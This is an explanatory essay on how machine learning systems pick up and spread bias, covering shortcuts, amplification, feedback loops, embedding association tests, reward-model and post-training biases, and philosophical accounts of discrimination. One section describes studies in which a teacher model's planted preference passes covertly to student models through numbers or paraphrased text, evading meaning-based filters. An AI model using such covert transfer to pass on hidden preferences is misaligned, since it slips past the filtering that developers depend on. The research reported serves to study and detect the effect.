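A model trained on correct labels can still rely on the wrong evidence. It may learn a shortcut, which is a rule based on an easy feature that merely accompanies the right answer. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020), which popularised the term, describes shortcuts as rules that do well on standard tests but fail when conditions change.

A well-known illustration is a classifier that separates wolves from huskies by looking for snow. Say that all the wolves in the training pictures stand on snow and all the huskies on grass. Snow covers much of the picture, so it gives a strong signal, +3 for snow and −3 for grass. The shape of the ears gives a weaker one, +1 for a wolf and −1 for a husky. The label is +1 for a wolf and −1 for a husky, and the model is

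score = A × ground + B × ears

Either feature alone could fit the pictures. But the slope for A is always three times the slope for B, because A's input is three times as large. If both start at zero, training therefore ends with A = 0.3 and B = 0.1. These values fit every training picture exactly, and the ground supplies nine tenths of each score. A husky on snow then scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the model classifies it as a wolf.

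Adding a million more pictures of wolves on snow and huskies on grass would not change A and B, but adding one correctly labelled husky on snow would change them completely, because only A = 0 and B = 1 fit all three kinds of picture. Real networks usually need many such counterexamples, because a rare exception adds little to the average loss and a large network can memorise it while still using the shortcut.

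Zech and colleagues (2018) found what was probably a shortcut in software that detected pneumonia from chest X-rays. They trained networks on X-rays from two hospital systems. In one, 34% of the X-rays showed pneumonia, and in the other about 1% did. The networks could also identify which system an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking patients by hospital alone would place a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it 86% of the time. The trained network did so 93% of the time on new X-rays from the same two systems, but only 82% of the time at a third. Such a shortcut is most dangerous for patients who are exceptions to it, such as someone with pneumonia at a hospital where the disease is rare.

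### Amplification

A model's outputs can be more skewed than the data it learned from. Zhao and colleagues measured this in *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017), using software that labelled what people in photographs were doing and whether they were men or women. Women appeared in about 67% of the training pictures of cooking. In the trained model's answers for new pictures, the cook was a woman about 84% of the time. The measure compares the two shares:

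amplification = share of women in the predictions − share of women in the training data

For cooking, the difference is 17 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues calculated this difference for each activity, using whichever gender was more common in the training pictures, and then averaged the differences.

Amplification can arise because a model must give one answer even when it is unsure. If 67% of cooks are women and some pictures show only a cook's hands, answering "woman" for all of those pictures would be right 67% of the time, while answering "woman" at random in 67% of cases would be right only 56% of the time (0.67² + 0.33²). The more accurate policy labels 100% of these cooks as women. A model that recognised gender in half of all the pictures and always answered "woman" for the rest would label 83.5% of cooks as women, close to what Zhao and colleagues found. More data would reduce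 this effect if it helped the model recognise the gender of more cooks, but it would not help with pictures that contain no clue to gender.

In *Directional Bias Amplification*, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) identified two problems with the original measure. It does not distinguish a model that mislabels male cooks as women from one that labels women as cooking when they are doing something else. It also does not account for how many men and women are in the data. In a dataset of 70 men and 30 women where ten of each are cooking, women are half of the cooks, so the original measure detects no bias to amplify. But 33% of the women are cooking, compared with 14% of the men, a gap of 19 points. If the model labels 12 women and 8 men as cooking, the gap grows to 29 points.

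*A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) used the newer measure, which subtracts the gap in the labels from the gap in the predictions. A negative result means the model has weakened the bias. The experiments used simple images whose biases the researchers could control. Amplification varied with model size and the amount of training data. It appeared mainly when a picture's group was easier to recognise than its correct label. This resembles a shortcut, since the model relies on the easier feature.

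Measured bias also depends on the choice of baseline. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) compared predictions with the true labels of the test pictures rather than with the training data, so that differences between the training and test sets would not be mistaken for the model's own effect. It found that networks could often lose more than 90% of their parameters without becoming much more biased, but that cutting further increased bias. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), found that the image generator Stable Diffusion seemed to amplify gender stereotypes about occupations, but much of the effect disappeared once they allowed for differences between the training captions and the test prompts.

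A model that does not amplify bias may still be badly biased. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) points out that removing amplification only reduces a model's bias to the level in its training data.

### Feedback

Once a model is in use, its decisions can determine which data its owners collect next. For example, suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but past records show by chance 12 incidents in the north and 10 in the south. Each day the police send their one patrol to the district with more recorded incidents, and the patrol finds something every other day. After 100 days the records show 62 incidents in the north and still 10 in the south. Every entry is true, and the police have more than three times as much data as before, but the data is more misleading because the north's share of recorded incidents has risen from 55% to 86% while its share of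 actual crime is still half.

Ensign and colleagues analysed this process mathematically in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018). One remedy is to divide the new incidents by the number of patrols, which would show the same rate in both districts, but only if the police sent some patrols south. Lum and Isaac, in *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), applied a published policing algorithm to drug arrests in Oakland, California. The algorithm would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, although survey data suggested that both groups used drugs at similar rates. The study was a simulation and did not show what any police force had done.

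Face recognition could produce a similar loop. Police databases consist largely of photographs of people the police have arrested. If heavier policing increased the number of photographs of the first group in Grother's example from 20,000 to 40,000, each search for a member of that group would produce 0.4 false matches on average instead of 0.2, with no change in the software. Some of those matches might lead to more arrests, which would add more photographs to the database.

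In lending, feedback can make a chance error permanent. Suppose a bank lends to a group only if at least 90% of the group's past borrowers have repaid, and the group's true repayment rate is 92%. If the bank has lent to 20 people from the group, there is a 21% chance that three or more have defaulted, which puts the recorded rate at 85% or less. For a group with 1,000 past borrowers, the chance of falling below 90% is only about 1%. Once the bank stops lending to the smaller group, it gets no new evidence about that group, so it can discover its mistake only by lending to some people its model would refuse. If the bank instead overestimated a group's repayment rate, it would keep lending, see the defaults and correct the error.

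## How human associations pass from text and ratings into language models

The biased scorers described so far learned from labels that people had attached to examples. A language model begins without such labels. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text, and the actual next word serves as the label. In post-training, developers train it to behave as an assistant, often using people's ratings of its answers. Human associations can enter at either stage.

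### How usage becomes distance

To see how similar usage leads to similar embeddings, suppose someone counts how often each of four words occurs near "lovely" and near "horrid" in a collection of text, and treats each word's two counts as a vector. Suppose "pleasant" occurs ten times near "lovely" and never near "horrid", and "unpleasant" does the reverse.

| Word | Near "lovely" | Near "horrid" | Similarity to "pleasant" | Similarity to "unpleasant" | Difference |
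|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rose | 96 | 28 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| daisy | 80 | 60 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| moth | 60 | 80 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| wasp | 28 | 96 | 0.28 | 0.96 | −0.68 |

The similarity between two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, divided by the product of their lengths. For "rose" (96, 28) and "pleasant" (10, 0), this gives (96 × 10 + 28 × 0) / (100 × 10) = 0.96. The similarity is high because writers often mention roses in pleasant contexts.

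Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, used such distances to build the Word Embedding Association Test. It takes two sets of target words, X and Y (here flowers and insects), and two sets of attribute words, A and B (here pleasant and unpleasant words). The association of a single word w is

s(w) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B

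and the effect size is

d = (average of s over X − average of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

In the toy example, the flowers average 0.44, the insects average −0.44, and the standard deviation is 0.50, so d is 0.88 / 0.50, or about 1.76. The largest possible value for two sets of equal size is 2. If all four differences were a tenth as large, d would still be 1.76, because the standard deviation would shrink too. The effect size measures how cleanly the two sets separate, so a high value does not mean the associations are strong.

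The test also estimates the probability of getting the result by chance. It does this by dividing the target words into two equal sets in every possible way. The four words in the toy example can be divided in six ways, and only one gives a difference as large as the one between flowers and insects, so the probability is one in six. With 25 flowers and 25 insects, there are more than 100 trillion possible divisions.

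### What the association test found

Caliskan and colleagues applied the test to embeddings that other researchers had made from 840 billion words of web text, using a method called GloVe. GloVe counts how often words occur within ten words of each other and compresses the counts into 300 numbers per word. The test's comparisons came from the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists measure how quickly people sort words. People respond faster when a task pairs ideas they already associate.

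| Comparison | Effect size in people | Effect size in embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers more pleasant than insects | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Musical instruments more pleasant than weapons | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| European American names more pleasant than African American names | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male names closer to career, female names to family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Male words closer to science, female words to the arts | 1.47 | 1.24 |

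The two columns use different scales, since one describes differences among people's response times and the other describes differences among words. The 1.81 for careers is therefore not evidence that the embeddings exaggerated a human bias. But every association the researchers tested appeared in the embeddings, in the same direction as in people.

They also tested names from a well-known hiring experiment, in which researchers sent out nearly 5,000 résumés that were identical except for the name. Applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to be offered an interview. In the embeddings, those names were also closer to pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.50. This is consistent with associations in language contributing to discrimination, but it does not establish which causes the other.

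Some associations were accurate. For 50 occupations, the strength of the association between the occupation's name and female words correlated at 0.90 with women's share of workers in that occupation in the United States in 2015. For first names that both sexes use, the correlation with census figures was 0.84. The 0.90 correlation shows that the embeddings placed occupations in roughly the right order and proportion, but not that the associations had the right overall strength, because tripling every association would leave the correlation unchanged.

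Small word lists are one weakness of the method. The three gender tests used only eight words in each set. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) reports that many studies of this kind also include no control words, such as random neutral ones. Without controls, it is hard to know how large a difference to expect between two arbitrary sets of words.

### Why facts and stereotypes arrive together

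Caliskan and colleagues sorted the associations they found into morally neutral ones (insects), problematic ones (names) and ones that simply reflect the current state of affairs (occupations). These categories are human judgments, since the embeddings contain only distances and the same calculation produced all three kinds of association.

The same holds for models that predict the next word. Suppose that, after "The nurse said that", the next word in the training text is "she" 90% of the time and "he" 10% of the time. If the model gives "she" a probability p and "he" the rest, its average loss is

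−0.9 × ln(p) − 0.1 × ln(1 − p)

which is smallest at p = 0.9. The loss there is 0.33, compared with 0.69 for a model that treats the two words as equally likely. The 90% might reflect how many nurses are women, or a habit among writers of imagining nurses as women, or some of each. The loss is the same in every case, so training favours the skewed prediction whatever its origin.

One reason facts and stereotypes are hard to separate is that an engineer who inspects the word vectors sees only that "nurse" is close to "she", and needs outside information, such as employment statistics, to judge whether the distance is accurate. Removing gender from the vectors would remove accurate associations along with prejudiced ones. Narayanan told Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots* that instead of trying to eliminate biases, "we should treat biases as part of the language" and decide explicitly which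 are acceptable in use.

### How ratings become rewards

The second channel opens in post-training. People see a question and two answers, and choose the better answer. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. Under the usual formula, which Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, sets out, the predicted chance that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is

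exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the raters' choices. Suppose raters see many pairs of equally good answers, one formal and one informal, and choose the formal one 60% of the time. The scores that fit best differ by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41.

Developers then train the assistant to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. For two possible answers, the ideal result of this training is

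final odds = original odds × exp(β × difference in score)

where β is larger when the penalty is weaker. If the original model was equally likely to give either answer and β is 1, the assistant will answer formally 60% of the time, like the raters. If β is 5, the odds become 1.5⁵, or 7.6 to one, and the assistant will answer formally 88% of the time. A mild preference among raters can thus become a strong one in the assistant.

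The formula also implies that when raters have no preference, their ratings do not correct a bias from the text. If pretraining left the odds at three to one in favour of the formal answer, they stay at three to one.

Ratings alone also cannot establish which preferences are biases. Suppose one rater's choices imply a bonus of 0.2 for formal answers and another's imply 0.6. The data show that the raters differ by 0.4, but not whether the right bonus is 0.2, 0.6 or zero. *BA-DPO* (2026), which presents a method for removing raters' biases during training, states more generally that the data determine the biases "only up to a common offset". Someone must therefore decide which features of an answer count as quality and which as bias, and *BA-DPO* recommends involving the people affected.

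### Biases in reward models

Several recent studies have measured what reward models favour, with mixed results. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 standard test items, before and after a program translated the items into African American English. All 17 did worse on the translated items at picking the answer that the test marked as better, by four percentage points on average. In one item, a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model scored a refusal higher when the exchange was in mainstream English, but scored an answer that revealed the PIN higher when it was in African American English.

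All 17 models also gave higher scores to mainstream English than to the translated text. The result did not hold for 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written, where six models favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American English and two showed no clear preference. The translations may partly explain the difference, since speakers of the dialect had rated one of the translation methods only moderately natural. But the human-written texts were mostly social media posts with no question attached, which reward models don't normally score.

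A later study, Elle's *The Dialect Tax* (2026), also found mixed results. It gave ten reward models the same problems and answers, with each problem written in both standard and African American English. Eight models scored the two versions differently on average, but the differences were small and changed direction with the subject. Scores were higher for standard English in problems about algorithms and for African American English in problems about logic and planning.

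Averages can also hide biases against particular groups. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested 27 models on pairs of sentences, one stereotypical and one not. Leading models tended to score the stereotypical sentence lower when it concerned race or religion, but higher when it concerned gender or occupation. These two sets of pairs are nearly equal in size (1,054 and 1,069), so a model that scored the stereotypical sentence lower in 55% of the first set and 45% of the second would do so in about 50% overall and appear neutral.

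Ghazaryan and Dönmez also found that models with higher scores on a standard benchmark were more likely to avoid racial stereotypes (a correlation of 0.56) but less likely to avoid gender stereotypes (−0.37). The correlations come from only 24 models, too few to be confident that higher-scoring models are worse on gender. But they suggest that developers who choose a reward model by its benchmark score cannot rely on getting a less biased one.

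Elle's 2025 study compared seven reward models' scores with answers to opinion surveys. The scores best matched the answers of people from the American South and people with less formal education. The models ranked 60 demographic groups in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.67, but differed in which stereotypes they favoured. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (Kumar, He and Markosyan, 2025) found that small race- or gender-related changes to the opening of a question could change which answer scored higher. This effect appeared in models of different designs trained on several public sets of ratings, and adding varied examples to the training data reduced it.

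### Where the reward models' biases come from

Raters may not be the only source of a reward model's biases, because the model usually starts as a pretrained language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared the answers that ten reward models scored highest as "the greatest thing ever". Models built on Meta's Llama favoured words about individual achievement and freedom more than models built on Google's Gemma, which favoured words about love and relationships. In one earlier comparison, the same developer had trained a Llama model and a Gemma model on the same ratings, but the top answer was a form of "Freedom" for the first and "Love" for the second.

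The pretrained models already showed this difference in the probabilities they gave to the words. Christian and colleagues then trained new pairs of reward models, one from Llama and one from Gemma, on the same ratings. They varied the amount of data and drew the ratings from two separate collections, which gave similar results. The gap narrowed early in training and then levelled off. Training on about 100,000 comparisons or more largely removed the difference between Llama and Gemma, but 100,000 did not close the gap between either of them and a third family, Qwen. A pair of models from other researchers still differed after more than 630,000 comparisons, although their training method was designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities.

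These results show that a reward model can contain values other than its raters', but they do not establish where racial or gender biases come from, because a preference for "freedom" over "love" is not a prejudice against anyone. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) gives further evidence that reward models can acquire preferences their raters do not share. The preferences of the models it tested conflicted with human preferences more than half the time when answers differed in vagueness or in their use of jargon.

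Language models appear to handle African American English worse than standard English even before they are trained on ratings. Elle's 2026 study measured how well nine pretrained models predicted the same problems written in each dialect. The loss was higher for African American English in every model, by 0.56 on average, so the models gave a typical next piece of text 57% as much probability (e^−0.56) as in standard English. Because Elle did not train any models, the study shows gaps at several stages but not how much each stage contributes to the gap in the final assistant.

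### Text written by other models

Developers increasingly train models on text written by other models. If a biased "teacher" model writes stories in which every engineer is a man, a "student" model can learn that association just as it would from human writing. Developers can look for such patterns and filter them out.

Text with no visible bias can also transmit bias. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original 2025 experiment, in which Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model, for example, that it was obsessed with cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student model trained only on those numbers sometimes acquired the preference for cats. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in several OpenAI models and one open model, and other researchers found it in another open model.

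Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, tested whether one model's preference can pass to another through ordinary language. A teacher model, instructed to love a particular animal, paraphrased existing text without changing its meaning. Training a student model on the paraphrases raised its preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points. The preference rose even when the text expressed dislike of the animal, so a filter that checks only the meaning of the text would not catch the transfer. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) reports that social biases can also pass through apparently harmless text to student models from three model families.

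Researchers dispute how much this matters in practice. As its title indicates, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a method of further training that leaves the original parameters unchanged and adjusts a small set of added ones. If that is right, the number experiments provide little evidence about pretraining, which normally adjusts all of a model's parameters. OpenAI does not disclose how it trains its customers' models, so outsiders cannot check whether the explanation fits the original results. The experimenters also deliberately gave the teachers strong preferences. An ordinary model's biases may be weaker, and text from many sources may dilute them.

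### Does alignment itself carry bias?

In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, July 2026), the psychologist Mahzarin Banaji and two colleagues argue that aligning models with human preferences "may itself be an instrument by which bias is propagated". Developers expected alignment to make models safer, they write, but the people whose preferences guide it have implicit biases. They also argue that alignment teaches models to give unbiased answers to open questions about groups but leaves the underlying associations, which still affect decisions.

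The claim that alignment adds bias and the claim that it fails to remove bias rest on different evidence. There are good examples of post-training adding a bias. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) found that post-training raised the rate at which models agreed with stereotypical statements from under 40% to over 80%. Most of the increase came when the models learned to imitate example answers, before the training on preferences. The suggested explanation was that the training data rewarded agreement with the user. If so, the raters' liking for agreeable answers mattered more than any prejudice against the groups in the statements.

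*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) similarly found that pretrained models almost never changed their answers because of misleading cues, such as a suggested answer in the question. In most of the model families tested, the internal pattern behind these changes was three to five times stronger after post-training. This supports the idea that alignment can strengthen a human-like weakness, though deferring to a hint is different from prejudice against a group.

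In the most direct test of prejudice, by contrast, training on human preferences neither added much covert bias nor removed it. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, trained Llama 3 on a public set of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. Before and after training, they gave the model tweets in African American English and the same content in standard English, and measured which personality traits it associated with each writer. The overall pattern stayed almost the same under three training methods, and also with other sets of preferences, longer training and a different starting model.

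That result supports the second claim of Marin-Llobet and colleagues better than the first. The formula for the final odds would also predict it if the ratings contained little information about dialect, and Mire and colleagues found that African American English is rare in such data. But Barnhart and colleagues used LoRA, and Meta's own version of Llama 3, which had much more post-training, showed a different pattern of associations. Larger quantities of ratings may therefore have effects that this experiment could not detect.

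Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tried to separate the effects of pretraining and post-training by swapping the post-training data of two models and measuring 32 biases in reasoning and judgement, including stereotyping. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same post-training data. Yet some biases were close to zero until post-training. In one model, for example, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable rose from −0.03 to 0.50 on a scale from −1 to 1. Pretraining may determine which biases a model is disposed to show, and post-training how strongly it shows them. The swapped data consisted of example answers rather than ratings, so the experiment did not directly test raters' influence.

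A direct test would train copies of one pretrained model on choices by different raters whose implicit biases the researchers had measured. If the copies' biases followed those of their raters, the case against alignment would be much stronger. None of these studies ran such a test, which would require records of who made each choice. *BA-DPO* recommends treating such records as personal data.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues also argue that biases compound from one generation of models to the next. They cite hiring experiments in which people working with a moderately biased system copied its racial preferences almost exactly. Those decisions may then enter the text and ratings that train later models. Whether the bias keeps growing depends on how much each model amplifies it and how much of the new data comes from earlier models. Suppose human text has a bias of 10 on some scale, each model's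 bias is 1.2 times that of its training data, and 30% of the data for each later model reflects the previous model's bias. The first model then has a bias of 12, the second has 12.7, and later models level off at about 13.1. If the share were 90%, the bias would grow without limit, because 1.2 × 0.9 is greater than 1. Marin-Llobet and colleagues estimate neither the amplification nor the share. They cite studies in which later models were more biased than earlier ones, but changes in size or training method could also explain the increase.

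## Why bias against people is more than a loss of efficiency

A machine that grades fruit can learn a bias in the same ways as one that assesses people. Suppose a packing plant trains a sorter mostly on smooth apples, and the sorter then throws out sound russets because it classifies their rough skin as damage. If it wastes 50 russets an hour at 40p each, the plant loses £20 an hour, the same as if the 50 apples were spread across all varieties. The plant can settle any complaint by paying its growers for the wasted fruit.

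Suppose a city uses software to decide 1,000 claims for housing benefit. All the claims are valid, but the software refuses 50 of them. In one version, the errors are spread evenly, so the software refuses 5% of every group. In another, all 50 errors fall on one ethnic group of 100 people, so it refuses half of that group. The average error is 5% in both versions, so ordinary training does not favor either one, but most people would judge the concentrated errors to be much worse.

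In both versions, 50 people lose the same benefit, so the explanation must involve who the victims are, how the city treated them, or how the pattern affects other members of the group.

### Theories of wrongful discrimination

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* starts by defining discrimination neutrally, as disadvantaging someone because of a trait they have. Software without motives can discriminate in this sense only if "because" refers to causes rather than to a decision-maker's motives. An employer who fires everyone shorter than 5′10″ will fire more women than men, even if he never considers their sex. Philosophers and lawyers call this indirect discrimination, and a model can do it without ever receiving anyone's race or sex. The definition leaves open whether the discrimination is wrong, and philosophers disagree about what would make it wrong.

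One answer is that bias harms people who are already badly off. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen and Richard Arneson defend versions of this view, in which an undeserved loss matters more the worse off its victim is. Suppose a loss to a member of the disadvantaged group counts double. The evenly spread errors then have a total weight of 5 × 2 + 45 × 1 = 55, and the concentrated ones 100. But if the 100 people were unusually well off and their losses counted half, concentrating the errors on them would be better than spreading them (25 against 47.5). Anyone who thinks discrimination against an advantaged group is just as wrong will reject that result.

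Critics of the harm view also point out that one person's discrimination adds almost nothing to a whole group's disadvantage, so it is hard to hold that person responsible for it. This objection has less force when software decides thousands of cases. Discrimination that does no harm is a harder problem for the view. In the encyclopedia's example, a man fires a woman because he dislikes women. He still seems to have wronged her, even though she finds a better-paid job and nobody ever learns his motive.

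Benjamin Eidelson argues that bias is wrong because it is disrespectful. To respect people as equals, a decision-maker must try to find out what their interests are and give those interests the same weight as anyone else's. Suppose two cities run the same benefits software and make the same 50 errors. Officials in the first never checked the results for the group of 100, because they cared less about it. Officials in the second tested carefully, but their sample was too small to show the problem. Only the first city's officials showed disrespect. Eidelson's view therefore explains what is wrong with negligence, but not why the second city's errors are also worse than evenly spread ones.

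Deborah Hellman holds that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, meaning that someone with power over them treats them in a way that expresses the view that they are worth less. What an act expresses depends on history. If the city once kept this ethnic group out of decent housing, refusing half of its claims may carry that message whatever the officials were thinking, whereas refusing half of the people whose surnames begin with K would not. Critics reply that a message matters morally only because of the harm it does or the attitude behind it. A tourist who unknowingly uses a foreign insult, and hurts nobody, does not seem to have done wrong.

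Sophia Moreau argues that discrimination can fail to treat people as equals in several ways. It can keep a group subordinate, deny people goods they need to take part in society as equals, or take away what she calls deliberative freedom, the freedom to make choices without always having to count one's race or sex as a drawback. A member of the group of 100 who is thinking of moving to a cheaper flat must consider an even chance that the city will wrongly refuse the claim. All 100 people bear that burden, including the 50 whose claims succeed. Some critics think that these wrongs all reduce to subordination, since people have to consider a trait in every decision only where a society already ranks people by it.

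In *Wrongful Discrimination*, Lippert-Rasmussen (2025) concludes that accounts based on harm, disrespect and social inequality each explain algorithmic discrimination less well than they explain standard cases of direct discrimination. He calls the prospects for a single account "bleak". But in the benefits example, all three accounts give some reason to think it worse if a city knowingly lets the errors fall on a disadvantaged group, and a designer can try to prevent that without first settling which account is right.

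### Allocative and representational harm

The benefits software does allocative harm, meaning it distributes resources or opportunities unfairly. A system does representational harm when it depicts a group as lesser, demeans its members or fails to recognise that they exist. An image search that shows only men for "surgeon" represents women unfavourably, even though it takes no job away from anyone. The two harms can occur together. Most entrants to the Beauty.AI contest had little money at stake, so if its jury was biased, the more serious harm was presenting light skin as more beautiful.

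*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) used this distinction to classify 146 papers on bias in language software. Thirty papers gave allocative harm as a reason for their work, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Fifty gave stereotyping as a reason, and 58 proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Some papers justified measuring stereotypes by the damage these might later do, for example in screening job applications, but did not measure that damage.

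Reducing one of these harms is poor evidence that the other has been reduced. A developer might make the embedding of "engineer" equally close to "man" and "woman" without changing a hiring program's decisions. A program could also make fair hiring decisions and still write insulting descriptions of the people it rejects.

Blodgett and colleagues argue that representational harm is bad in its own right, because people use language to maintain social hierarchies. In the United States, for example, people have portrayed the speech of non-white groups as deficient to justify treating its speakers as less capable. On Hellman's view, a demeaning depiction can be wrong even if it has no further effect. Someone who counts only harm to well-being needs evidence that such depictions hurt people or change how others treat them.

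### When one model decides everywhere

Algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms, can be harmful even by the standards of the firms that use them. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that firms may all have good reason to adopt a more accurate algorithm and yet all end up with worse recruits.

Suppose two firms hire one person each, in random order, from three candidates of whom only one is any good. Each firm's own recruiters rank the good candidate first 60% of the time. A program that both firms could buy does so 70% of the time, but gives both the same ranking. When the good candidate does not come first, second and third place are equally likely. A firm's chance of hiring the good candidate is then:

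| | Other firm uses its recruiters | Other firm uses the program |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiters | 44% | 40.5% |
| Firm uses the program | 50.5% | 42.5% |

Buying the program is the better choice for each firm, whatever the other does. But when both buy it, each has a 42.5% chance, compared with 44% if both had used their recruiters. If the program wrongly puts a poor candidate first, the firm that hires second works from the same mistaken ranking, whereas separate recruiters would have assessed the good candidate independently. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves that self-interested choices in this kind of game cannot reduce the total quality of hires to less than half of the best achievable. It describes this result as "rather reassuring", though a loss of nearly half would still be large.

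These are losses to employers. Deborah Hellman and the philosopher Kathleen Creel have raised a different worry, that a shared algorithm will shut the same people out of every opportunity. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) tested this on about 4.2 million real applications to 156 employers. All the employers used software from pymetrics, which scored people on how they played a set of online games. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them. If each position had independently turned down 41.8% of applicants, the overall average, the figure would have been about 3% (0.418⁴). Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, compared with about 0.02% by the same calculation. In their own comparison, which allowed for differences between positions, Bommasani and colleagues also found more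 repeated rejection than chance would produce.

By contrast, they found no excess in an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large American companies. Rejections there closely matched what independent decisions would produce. But the researchers had designed the made-up applicants to be equally appealing, so employers had little reason to agree about them. Real applicants differ, and even independent recruiters would tend to reject the same weak ones. Some of the excess among real applicants may therefore reflect agreement about ability rather than a shared mistake.

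Bommasani and colleagues also had the company run 939 applicants through 495 of its models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them, so by the software's standard everyone was suited to something. Yet in a simulation where people applied to jobs related to those they had actually sought, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%. Ten would have been enough if the models' decisions had been independent of each other.

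The same data showed how overall figures can hide bias against a group. Across all positions, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. American regulators may start to investigate when the ratio is below 0.8. But in 10.6% of positions, the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 and the gap was too large to attribute to chance. About a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to those positions. Most people in the data had not stated their race, so the true extent of the bias is uncertain.

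Buying models from different companies may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different language models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten models from different developers choose between pairs of fictional job applicants, and counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten usually preferred the rival. If the models' preferences were random and independent, about 1% of applicants would be excluded. The models excluded 5.6% before post-training and 17.3% after it.

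Most of that increase came from growing agreement about qualifications, which employers would welcome. But post-training also made the models 3.6 percentage points less likely to choose older applicants. Afterwards they excluded 20.1% of applicants over 40 and 14.5% of younger ones. They tended to favour Black and female applicants, so they did not reproduce every familiar prejudice. The applicants were short synthetic profiles, and no employer was using the models in this way, so the figures show that the models tend to agree but don't measure how many people have lost work.

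Hedden and Raghavan (2026) give the main reply to the worry about exclusion in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will be out of work whether the employers use one algorithm or 90, though sharing an algorithm changes which ten. Sharing one also doesn't clearly make the exclusion of a whole group more likely. If every available algorithm ranks some group at the very bottom, relying on one of them is certain to exclude that group. If none of them ranks a group that low, relying on one is certain not to exclude a whole group, but a mixture of algorithms still could by chance.

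The argument holds when the number of jobs is fixed, but the number of loans or benefit awards need not be. A bank that wrongly refuses a sound borrower does not have to lend to someone else, so a mistake shared by several banks can reduce the number of people who get loans. How long exclusion lasts also matters. If a different ten people are jobless each year, 100 people lose one year of work each over a decade, whereas if the same ten stay jobless, they lose ten years each. Hedden and Raghavan answer that any decent algorithm will revise its rankings as people gain experience and qualifications. Those revisions help less if the algorithm also marks people down for having been out of work.

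### When group membership improves accuracy

The examples so far involve mistakes, but some unequal treatment makes predictions more accurate. Economists use the term statistical discrimination when a decision-maker treats a person's group as evidence about that person. Edmund Phelps analysed it in 1972. According to Neri's summary of the result in *Labor & Personnel Economics*, an employer who sees two candidates with identical test scores will prefer the one from the group with the higher expected productivity.

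Suppose true ability averages 60 in group A and 50 in group B, with a variance of 150 within each group, and that a test measures ability with an error variance of 100. The best estimate of a person's ability is

w × test score + (1 − w) × group average, where w = 150 / (150 + 100) = 0.6

Two people who both score 70 then get different estimates:

- Group A: 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 60 = 66
- Group B: 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 50 = 62

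An employer who hires above 65 takes the first applicant and rejects the second. Using group membership makes the predictions more accurate, lowering the average squared error from 63.6 to 60 if the groups are equal in size. A model trained to minimise that error will use group membership, or a proxy for it, whenever it can. The four-point penalty is efficient, but justice seems to require treating applicants with the same score the same way.

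Most of the theories above give some reason to object even though the estimate is accurate. The penalty adds to the disadvantage of a group that may already be worse off, and it makes people in group B see their membership as a drawback. Eidelson also argues that respect requires treating people as individuals, by giving proper weight to the evidence of what they have made of their own lives. This still allows some generalisation, since a test score is evidence only because of how it relates to ability in other people. But an employer can find out more about the person. Averaging four independent tests would cut the error variance to 25 and raise w to about 0.86, which would reduce the penalty from 4 points to 1.4. How much an employer should spend on this is a moral question that we can't settle with the loss function.

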